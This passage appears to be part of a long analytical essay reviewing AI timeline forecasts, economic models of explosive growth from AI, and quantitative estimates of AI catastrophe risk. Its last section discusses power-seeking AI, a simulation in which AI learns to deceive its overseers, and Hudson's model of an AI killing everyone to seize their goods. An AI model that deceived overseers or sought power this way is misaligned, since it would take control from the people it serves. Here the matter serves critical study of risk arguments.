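By August the team wanted a measure with a clearer finishing line. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, propose "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes

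log₂(19) × 5 = 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 delays that date by only about three and a half months, whereas Lifland's original range for the required time horizon was one month to 1,200 years.

The weak point is now the estimate of current uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of the results from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date by almost two years, to early 2030. METR thought its results were biased downwards, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, which may be biased upwards.

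The team also tried anchoring the model to revenue, and was somewhat reassured when time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three versions use the same model of research and the same people chose their inputs.

In November the dates moved much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Such an AI would make human researchers unnecessary, so it is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. Less than three months earlier, Lifland had not expected even an Automated Coder until 2030.

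The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical pace, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, this had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November.

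The forecasters updated their estimate by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In these runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This is a standard way to learn from evidence, but here the result depends heavily on the least reliable part of the model. The remaining runs come from the extreme end of distributions that the forecasters had mostly guessed, and different guesses about those tails would give a different date. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters suggested a few reasons why their model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

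The evidence behind the new figure is hard for outsiders to assess. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers. Much of the evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

### What a longer horizon means

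AI progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, and Ord gives chess ratings as an example. Ratings are defined so that a lead of 400 points means an expected result of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78 per cent a year. Both descriptions are correct, and neither shows whether the program's skill at chess is accelerating.

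Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability works like a temperature scale, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Without equal units, a measure can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. The dispute over the 10 per cent rule is partly about this problem. METR's graph gives every doubling of task length the same height. Lifland suspects that going from one month to two is easier than going from one day to two, while titotal suspects that it may be harder, and the graph cannot show which of them is right.

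The AI Futures Project also argues that each doubling will take less time than the last because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so its horizon must at some point become infinite. Ord replies that an infinite horizon might mean only perfect reliability on the kind of task in the test. For example, adding a billion numbers by hand would take a person decades, but an ordinary computer program does it without error, so the program has an infinite horizon for addition without being superintelligent.

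In a simple model, an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. If that chance falls steadily from 4 per cent to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, the AI's time horizon rises from 17 hours to 23, 34, 69 and then infinity. Steady progress in reducing mistakes can therefore produce a time horizon that reaches infinity in a finite time. An infinite time horizon means only that the fatal mistakes have stopped, and an AI could reach it on well-specified coding tasks while still choosing poor research directions.

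Time horizons appear to be much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than horizons on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than on Google's. The projections in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times too long for both companies.

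The forecast already allowed for part of this gap. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about six months on real work, but set the target at 10 years on METR's tasks, a 20-fold allowance. A constant gap would also only delay events, since horizons that double every 3.6 months grow 33-fold in about 18 months. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap has been widening, because the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If the gap keeps widening, no fixed allowance will be enough. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but they cover the kind of work the forecast is about.

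### Scenarios or numbers

Some forecasters would spend less time collecting numbers and more time writing scenarios. They argue that an expert who names a date on request has rarely thought hard about it, so the number gives a false sense of precision. Writing a detailed scenario makes people connect one event to the next and notice contradictions. They admit, however, that scenario writers can get lost in a make-believe world.

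*AI 2027* offers some support for this view. Its story includes China's theft of an AI model, conflict between AI and its developers, and decisions by governments, whereas the timing simulation assumes that no government intervenes. It also made predictions that people could check within months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the story, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85. By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. The team was grading its own predictions, and the results depend on the method. Averaging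 over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the 65 per cent figure to 75.

The grading also shows why a scenario needs numbers. METR's 80 per cent horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulated run that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph. Someone who checked progress against the graph would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo also had to go back to their model to turn a pace of 65 per cent into a date. Simple division put the scenario's rise to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

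Readers also cannot tell from a story how likely it is. If a scenario has ten main steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is about 11 per cent. Many readers took 2027 to be the authors' central forecast, but their median forecasts were later. Planners who use scenarios usually write several and look for policies that would work in all of them. *AI 2027* follows a single path until it divides near the end, so it is poorly suited to that purpose.

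Lifland estimates that the timing model received about 5 per cent as much effort as the story, and he was surprised that so much of the serious criticism was about the model. But critics could run the model, find that its forecast hardly depended on the data, and persuade its authors to change it. They could also dispute the story's assumptions, but they had to wait to find out whether its events would happen.

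## Explosive economic growth and its critics

World output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year. Some researchers think AI able to do most human work would raise this at least tenfold, to 30 per cent a year or more, which they call explosive growth. At 30 per cent, output would double every 2.6 years. Others expect hardly any change. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts for the next decade in which AI adds anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth. AI could take over research at AI companies long before it had much effect on the rest of the economy.

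### Workers that can be built

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that growth is slow today mainly because an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more people. If AI could do human work, output would pay for more AI workers, which would produce more output.

Their simplest model has no new technology:

Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3

Here Y is output, L is the number of workers (human or AI), K is the value of buildings and equipment, and A is a constant fitted to the US economy of 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, from the price of computing power and an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. In the mix of investment that grows fastest, each AI worker has about $6,400 of equipment. The loop then works as follows:

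- One more AI worker, with equipment, costs about $21,400.
- It produces about $32,400 a year.
- If the economy saves 20 per cent of its output, about $6,500 of this goes into investment, which pays for 30 per cent of another equipped worker.

Workers, equipment and output therefore all grow by 30 per cent a year. The table shows how much this rate depends on the cost of an AI worker.

| Cost of an AI worker | Annual growth, saving 20 per cent | Annual growth, saving 40 per cent |
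|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 150 per cent | 300 per cent |
| $15,000 | 30 per cent | 60 per cent |
| $115,000 (with a $100,000 industrial robot) | 7 per cent | 14 per cent |
| $150,000 (if the brain performs 10^16 FLOP per second) | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the higher brain estimate would make explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices, but they expect computing power to become much cheaper. The table also leaves out depreciation. If chips and equipment lost 30 per cent of their value each year, an economy that saved 20 per cent would spend all its savings on replacements and would not grow. Saving 40 per cent would bring growth back to 30 per cent. The omission matters because Erdil and Besiroglu's own price estimate assumes that a chip is used for only three years.

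The model also extrapolates a standard formula a long way. American workers in 2019 had about $390,000 of buildings and equipment each, 60 times as much as these AI workers. The formula implies that an AI worker with so little would still produce 29 per cent as much as an American, but nobody has observed an economy equipped like that. If each AI worker needed as much equipment as an American, growth would be about 6 per cent a year, even if the AI itself were free. That assumption might be too pessimistic for AI that writes software, but not for AI that builds houses.

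New ideas would speed up the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu add the research equation, using an estimate for the US economy in which the returns to research, r, are about 0.32. Doubling research input then eventually raises productivity by 25 per cent. Suppose that doubling all workers and equipment multiplies output by 2^d. If research doubles too, output rises by a factor of 2^(d + r), and growth accelerates if

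d + r > 1

So d only has to exceed 0.68. If copying every factory and its staff would double output, d is 1 and any positive r is enough. A software intelligence explosion needs an r above 1 because only research feeds back into it. The threshold is much lower in this model because production feeds back as well. In a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek also find that production matters more, since fully automating it would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research might not.

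### Human teachers and human chess players

People who doubt that growth will explode usually name a bottleneck that would hold it back. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine such objections and, where they can, calculate how extreme the parameters must be for the bottleneck to apply. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* summarizes their review.

One objection is that people will always want some things from other people. Computers play better chess than any human, but audiences still watch human tournaments. Suppose that consumers insist on human work for a fraction f of all goods and services, and that AI supplies unlimited amounts of the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu use the constant-elasticity function, where a more negative ρ means that one good is a worse replacement for another. If everyone moves into the work that only people can do, output rises by a factor of

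f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

| Share that must be human work | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 64 million | 36,000 | 89 |
| 10 per cent | 1 million | 3,200 | 32 |
| 25 per cent | 4,100 | 128 | 8 |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider 5 to 10 per cent and a ρ of about −0.4 realistic, which would allow output to rise more than a thousandfold. They conclude that this objection is "very unlikely" (a probability of 1 to 10 per cent) to prevent explosive growth.

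The objection is much weaker once it is quantified, but it keeps some force for the values in the bottom right of the table. An eightfold rise amounts to 30 per cent a year only if it takes less than eight years. The eightfold figure also assumes that displaced workers find new jobs in the human-only sector. If none did, the factor would be f^(1/ρ), and output would only double. In discussing AI too unreliable to work unsupervised, Erdil and Besiroglu themselves accept that a human share of 25 per cent and a ρ of −2 could well prevent explosive growth. The larger factors also require an enormous number of AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million.

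Scarce land and energy seem more likely to limit how long explosive growth could last than to prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up land could expand about a hundredfold and energy use a thousandfold. If both had to grow in proportion to output, growth of 30 per cent a year would reach the land limit in 18 years and the energy limit in 26.

Erdil and Besiroglu have no comparable calculation for regulation and rely on history. England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s, but smugglers spread the technology anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI would be even harder to hold back because it is worth more. The analogy is reasonable, but it is still verbal reasoning, and regulators may find a few large data centres more easily than a smuggled blueprint.

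### If automation is slow

The strongest objection is that AI will take over the economy's tasks too slowly for explosive growth. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years is growth of only 12 per cent a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the gap in training computation between AI that noticeably affects the economy and AI that can do everything is probably no more than ten orders of magnitude. AI would cross a gap of that size in about ten years if effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, or in 25 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year, as Cotra assumed. They consider 30 to 40 years about the slowest plausible transition.

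They also argue that the last tasks matter most. If ρ is −1, the formula above gives output proportional to 1/f². Suppose AI takes over 1 per cent of the economy's original tasks every year for a century. Output grows by 2 per cent in the first year, by 4 per cent when people still do half of the tasks, and by 31 per cent when they do only 8 per cent. A very slow transition could therefore still end in explosive growth.

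But this depends on AI automating the same number of tasks every year until none are left. If AI instead automates 1 per cent of the *remaining* tasks each year, output grows by 2 per cent a year forever. Growth exceeds 30 per cent only if the share of tasks left to people falls by more than 12 per cent a year. No economy-wide data show which pattern automation will follow. AI has quickly taken over part of the research at Anthropic, but it is unusually good at that kind of work. Nursing and construction could take much longer. Erdil and Besiroglu use their judgement, rather than the formula, to rate slow automation as "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, which on their scale means a 10 to 33 per cent chance.

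### A billion little bottlenecks

In *The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023, the economist Matt Clancy debated Besiroglu on whether AI would cause explosive growth. Both assumed AI that could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu gave a 65 per cent chance that growth would then be at least ten times as fast as in the past century for at least a decade. Clancy gave the same outcome a 10 to 20 per cent chance.

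Clancy argues from history that machines have been replacing workers for a long time, on docks, on assembly lines and in offices full of human "computers". Firms could build as many of these machines as they wanted, and the displaced workers moved to other tasks. Yet US output per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year for over a century. The formula gives this result when machines take over a steady share of the remaining tasks. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each did a narrow job and needed costly changes around them, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once. Developers can also make AI more capable by adding computing power, which is much easier to expand than the number of engineers.

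Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI-driven growth. Robots may lag behind software. An AI may have to learn some jobs at the speed of an apprentice, because nobody has recorded the necessary data. Crops need time to grow, new drugs need trials, and many professions require licences. Some benefits of extra intelligence would also cancel out, for example when rival advertisers or political parties use it against each other. Besiroglu thought AI could avoid many of the delays, for instance by testing a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one after another. Clancy found such answers speculative and stressed that no single bottleneck had to be decisive, since different ones would hold back different industries.

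Testing objections one at a time does not show how likely it is that at least one of them succeeds. Erdil and Besiroglu rate five of the nine objections they consider "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth and four "very unlikely". If the objections were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be between 43 and 91 per cent. They argue that the chance is lower because the objections are related. For example, AI that can overcome one bottleneck can probably overcome others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given AI that can do most work. But they do not estimate how closely the objections are related, so their overall figure is also a judgement, as is Clancy's.

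### A decade of AI or an automated economy

Daron Acemoglu, one of the best-known economists to write about AI, expects far less growth. He estimates that AI will add less than 2 per cent in total to US output over ten years, or about 0.2 per cent a year (reported in Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*).

Much of the gap between this figure and 30 per cent a year comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will do. If AI made 5 per cent of all work 30 per cent cheaper, output would rise by roughly 1.5 per cent. But if it could do just 1 per cent of tasks in unlimited quantities at almost no cost, the formula with a ρ of −0.65 would give a rise of about 2.6 per cent. A total below 2 per cent therefore implies that AI will take over very little work within the decade, or will be only somewhat cheaper than people. Erdil and Besiroglu instead ask what happens once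 AI can do nearly everything, so someone could accept Acemoglu's figure for the next ten years and still expect explosive growth later.

Clancy and Besiroglu assume AI with the same capabilities, but disagree about how quickly businesses could put it to work and how far to trust a growth model outside the conditions in which economists developed it. Clancy thought such models could show that AI would probably raise growth, but not by how much. Besiroglu answered that growth has sped up before, after the invention of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution, and that several East Asian economies have grown by more than 10 per cent a year. Clancy pointed out that a sudden supply of intelligence had not caused any of these accelerations.

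### Equations that settle the question in advance

A deeper criticism concerns endogenous growth theory, which models technology as a product of the economy it helps grow. These models are very sensitive to returns to scale, measured by d + r. If this sum is slightly above 1, output goes to infinity, and if it is slightly below, growth fades away. Critics also doubt that increasing returns in a firm or city extend to the whole economy, because a growing city draws workers away from other places. People who move from poor countries to rich ones often earn far more with the same skills, which suggests that institutions and existing technology matter more than the number of workers. On that view, a billion extra AI workers might achieve much less than the models imply.

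The sensitivity matters less for a burst of growth than for the distant future. Suppose there are no new ideas and d is 0.9, so doubling all workers and equipment raises output by only 87 per cent. Growth then slows, but workers and equipment must increase a thousandfold before their growth rate halves. The doubt about institutions is harder to answer with these equations, which leave institutions out.

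Modellers can also exclude explosive growth by assumption. Sandberg observed in 2010 that published growth models generally seemed to use equations for knowledge that ruled it out as "unrealistic". He quotes a 2007 paper that applied the power law dA/dt = kA^p to knowledge, on the conditions that knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date and that it shrinks towards zero only in the infinitely distant past. An exponent above 1 violates the first condition and an exponent below 1 violates the second, so the paper arrived at p = 1, or exponential growth, without any evidence about how knowledge grows.

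Sandberg objects that a simplified model does not have to hold forever, so reaching infinity is no reason to reject it. Most economic models predict steady growth, but this is weak evidence for steady growth if they could not have predicted anything else. Models that predict an explosion can have the same problem, because assuming increasing returns and an unlimited supply of workers largely determines the result.

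### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a model of AI development with a model of the world economy. An imaginary planner divides output among consumption, chips, AI research and ordinary equipment to maximize the value people get from consumption over time. Larger training runs let AI do more tasks. Chips not used for training run AI workers, whose output pays for more chips and research.

While AI is taking over the economy, output in the model grows by roughly 6 to 60 per cent a year, 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent. Epoch AI advises against treating these numbers as precise predictions. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The planner would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the sum announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho take this gap as some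 evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that investors may see something the model leaves out.

Potlogea and Ho find the general pattern more informative. Growth can exceed 20 per cent when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks, and it passes 30 per cent when AI can do between 50 and 70 per cent. To make the model more conservative, they assumed that investors could not capture all the benefits of research and were unsure whether AI would ever do more than 30 per cent of tasks, and that displaced workers did not move to other tasks. Growth was still 12 per cent when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, and became explosive around full automation. They could have added more bottlenecks, but worried that this would force the result they wanted.

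The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists large omissions from its model, including limits on training data, competition between AI companies and new kinds of work for people. The model treats physical and mental tasks alike, so AI can do physical work without robots, and it assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task. These choices mostly make its projected growth too fast.

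The model also assumes that technology outside AI never improves, which makes its growth too slow. The paper explains that letting AI improve this technology would often produce hyperbolic growth, which is hard to handle in a model where a planner adds up all future consumption. Sandberg described a similar practice, but these modellers say openly that they made the assumption partly for convenience and that it may bias their results downwards. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called some of its assumptions controversial but welcomed the equations as "a starting point to argue about".

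### Profits that buy more research

GATE's planner decides how much to invest, but AI companies can also pay for more research out of their own earnings. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens. A better model brings in revenue, which the company spends on chips to help produce the next model. The company can grow very quickly this way while national output hardly changes.

Spending AI revenue on more chips could sustain a software explosion that would otherwise die out. Suppose r is 0.7 for AI software, meaning that each doubling of the number of AI researchers yields 0.7 doublings of software efficiency. Progress then slows on a fixed stock of chips. But if each doubling of efficiency also earns enough to buy 50 per cent more chips, the number of AI researchers triples instead of doubling. That leads to 0.7 × log₂(3), or about 1.1, further doublings of efficiency,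 and progress accelerates. This loop would be slower than one based on software alone, however, because buying chips and building data centres takes much longer than copying software.

Davidson and colleagues generalise the idea to an economy with many kinds of research. Progress in one field can make research in others more productive, as when better software helps chip designers. Higher economic output also funds more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A field can therefore contribute to an explosion even if its own returns are too low to cause one. This explains why their simulation reached a singularity even though AI automated very little work outside software research.

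An estimate of r for software alone may thus understate the chance of an explosion, and a verbal argument that covers one industry at a time can leave out the same interaction. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, a condition Clancy doubts will be met.

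## The probability of an AI catastrophe

Models of explosive growth generally assume that AI keeps working for people. Researchers who fear that people could lose control of it have mostly argued in prose, and Tyler Cowen criticised them for this in May 2023 on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to the show's summary, which Cowen posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thought the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state more power over a risk that was far from certain.

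Tyler Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world was supposed to end. As far as he could tell, nobody had produced one in about 20 years of serious discussion. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him contrasting this with COVID and climate change, where there are many models that anyone can look at and judge, and that researchers then test against data.

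Cowen had described the kind of model he wanted in a blog post the month before, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued that evolution would probably favour AIs over people, and put the chance of doom above 80 per cent. Cowen asked for a model with two mechanisms that he thought Hendrycks had neglected: people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and they can reward an AI for good work, much as an employer rewards staff. He wanted the model to set out what each party would gain from its choices, as an economic model does.

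### Three replies to Cowen

Some people replied to Cowen that relevant models already existed. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had published one in 2015, and Alexander Turner and colleagues another in 2021. Both support instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges to such theorems and argues that the challenges apply to both models. Even if the theorems survive, they are about what an AI would want and don't answer Cowen's question of how the world would end.

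One reader of the forum post thought that any model would be a "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knows which kind of AI will be built or what it will prefer. This is a good reason to distrust a precise forecast, but it is an equally good reason to distrust confident prose, since anyone who writes that AI will or won't kill everyone also needs a view about what it will prefer. The objection doesn't apply to a model used only to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

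Others thought equations would add little to a simple argument about an AI that is far more capable than people and has a goal it can't achieve if they survive. The AI safety researcher Rubi Hudson held this view at first, and suspected that a modeller could get any result by choosing the assumptions. Another reader built a small simulation and sent it to Cowen. In the simulation, AI becomes better aligned with human wishes until it learns to deceive its overseers, and then alignment collapses. The reader and Cowen agreed that it was interesting but not evidence.

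### An AI that can take everything

Hudson later answered Cowen with a model after all. The model starts from a textbook market, in which people trade goods they already own and nobody produces anything. Everyone owns some of each good and always prefers more. Prices adjust until demand for each good equals supply.

Hudson then makes one of the traders a superintelligent AI and gives it a choice before trading begins. If k = 0, the AI trades like everyone else. If k = 1, it kills the others and takes their goods. The amount it can spend is

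(1 − k) × the value of its own goods + k × the value of everyone's goods

Suppose the AI owns 1 per cent of the economy. It can trade wheat for electricity, but its goods will still be worth 1 per cent of the total. If it kills everyone, it gets all the wheat and electricity. Hudson proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI.

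The proof is that an AI that kills everyone can consume everything there is, which is at least as much as it could get by trading. Since more consumption is always better in the model, killing can't leave the AI worse off. The same proof would work for a person or a company with the same choice, because the model's traders care only about their own consumption. Hudson concedes that adding the choice to kill "feels almost like cheating".

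The result depends on seizure being free and certain to succeed. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q, and the AI loses everything if it fails. An AI that owns 1 per cent of the economy and values every extra unit of wealth equally would attack if q were above 1 per cent. A more cautious AI, whose satisfaction is proportional to the square root of its wealth, would attack only if q were above 10 per cent. If the AI owned a quarter of the economy, the thresholds would be 25 and 50 per cent. Cowen had asked whether AIs would be cautious in this sense, and the answer greatly affects how likely success must be before an AI would attack.

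Hudson's model doesn't address the main disagreements about AI risk, because it assumes that the AI can kill everyone and has no wish to spare them. Hudson discusses both assumptions in prose, arguing that an AI running many copies of itself might gain a huge technological lead, and that nobody yet knows how to specify a goal that is both safe and useful. It is also uncertain whether AI will pursue a fixed goal at all, since today's language models don't clearly do so.

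The model still makes vague objections harder. Someone who thinks AI would rather trade with people than kill them has to change something in it. One reader suggested adding production, since living people could make things the AI wants. Someone else might assume that seizure has drawbacks for the AI, or that other AIs could prevent it. Hudson wanted sceptics to show which assumption they rejected, and the model is simple enough for them to do that.

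### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to calculate the risk. It describes such mechanisms in words and assigns probabilities to the steps between them to estimate how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith uses this term for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, including extinction and a permanent loss of control. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

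| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build and afford AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help it | 65 per cent | 65 per cent |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making AI that looks attractive to deploy but would seek power in unintended ways | 40 per cent | 21 per cent |
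| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65 per cent | 14 per cent |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 per cent | 5.4 per cent |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 per cent | 5.1 per cent |

The two probabilities of 40 per cent reduce the result most. For the third premise, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build AI that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers need only AI that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and testing might reveal many problems before release. For the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars is about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, so the world might recover and change course.

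Carlsmith called his 5 per cent estimate "highly-unstable". Low and high answers to the same questions gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to above 10 per cent. Fairly small changes are enough to produce such a rise, since raising only the two 40 per cent figures to 60 would give 11.6 per cent. Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had chosen his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3 per cent, then corrected it to about 4.

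Carlsmith gave numbers anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" makes it hard to see who disagrees with whom. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), a reply by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows the benefit. It uses a shorter version of the argument with three premises.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
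| Developers can build and afford such AI | 65 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to deploy | 35 per cent | 95 per cent |
| It takes power from people on a catastrophic scale | 20 per cent | 95 per cent |
| All three | 5 per cent | 77 per cent |

Soares's result is 17 times as high. The first premise accounts for a factor of 1.3, the second for 2.7 and the third for almost 5, so their main disagreement is about what happens after the AI exists.

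Carlsmith and Soares gave verbal reasons for that disagreement. Carlsmith hoped that a serious accident would frighten governments into action. Soares thought that few AIs could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there might be no such accident. He also expected governments to waste any warning. He thought they had wasted the one from COVID, since they still hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling but mentioned the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He was also sympathetic to Soares's point about accidents and was considering a higher probability for his own fifth premise.

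### Do long arguments give low numbers?

Soares also objected to the method. People who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the final answer. At about 50 per cent per premise, six premises give 1.6 per cent and three give 12.5 per cent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 per cent is between the two, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from the number of premises. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

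A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of several premises correctly and still get the wrong answer by forgetting how much the truth of one premise should change our view of the next. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. In a dangerous world, each of six premises independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and in a safe world each has a 10 per cent chance. Each premise then has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6 per cent. But the chance that all six are true is about 27 per cent, almost all of it from the dangerous world. The forecaster would get this answer by giving the first premise 50 per cent, the second 82 per cent, and each of the rest about 90 per cent if the earlier ones are true.

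Carlsmith had warned of this problem in the report, and said he had raised his fourth probability a lot because of the earlier premises. Soares thought he had not raised such probabilities enough. Carlsmith replied that some predictions do need many things to happen. The prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them deserves a very low probability, and splitting it into steps shows why. He also thought three premises were close to the minimum for this argument. His three-premise version also gives 5 per cent, but he had chosen its numbers to be consistent with the longer version, so the agreement is weak evidence.

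Soares suggested also writing the case for survival as a list of requirements. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. His illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive even if not all three requirements were met. If they had a 50 per cent chance of surviving in those cases, the overall probability of survival would be 61 per cent.

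Carlsmith acknowledged that the same objection applies to his list, since AI could cause a catastrophe without satisfying all six premises. His product gives a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and Soares's example gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. That leaves more than 70 per cent for futures in which at least one condition on each list fails, and neither calculation shows how those futures end. Carlsmith assumed that power-seeking AI causes no catastrophe in nearly all of them, adding only a percentage point or two for other routes to catastrophe. That assumption needs a separate defence, because multiplying the probabilities of the premises doesn't support it.

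### An adjustable diagram

*A model based approach to AI existential risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive diagram. Users can move a slider for each premise, compare their answers with those of experts who reviewed the report, and decide how much weight to give each person. The reviewers' median result was about 9 per cent. Users can also add broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom, and choose how much they count against the detailed argument.

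The team hoped that a shared model would help opposing camps talk to each other. They cite a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. That result is encouraging, but the dispute was about physical objects that people could inspect. In AI risk, the team notes, one expert may put the probability of a premise at 15 per cent and another at 80.

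The diagram also helped resolve the puzzle of why more uncertainty about an argument's inputs seemed to lower the estimated risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put ranges on the probabilities in an argument like Carlsmith's and arrived at a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent. Martin, Chrisman and Englander found the same effect when they made Carlsmith's inputs more uncertain. The median risk fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent.

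A simple case with two independent premises shows what went wrong. If each has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 25 per cent. Suppose instead that each probability is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent. The product is then equally likely to be 1, 9, 9 or 81 per cent. The median falls to 9 per cent, but the mean is still 25 per cent. If survival, rather than catastrophe, required both things to happen, the median chance of survival would fall to 9 per cent, and the same uncertainty would seem to make the world more dangerous.

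We need the mean to make a decision, because it is the overall chance of the catastrophe. Bates had argued that "means are misleading" in such calculations, and the median does describe most of the range. But using the median to decide on precautions would ignore the possibility that matters most, here the 81 per cent. This would be very hard to see in prose, where being less sure of an argument usually sounds like a reason to worry less.

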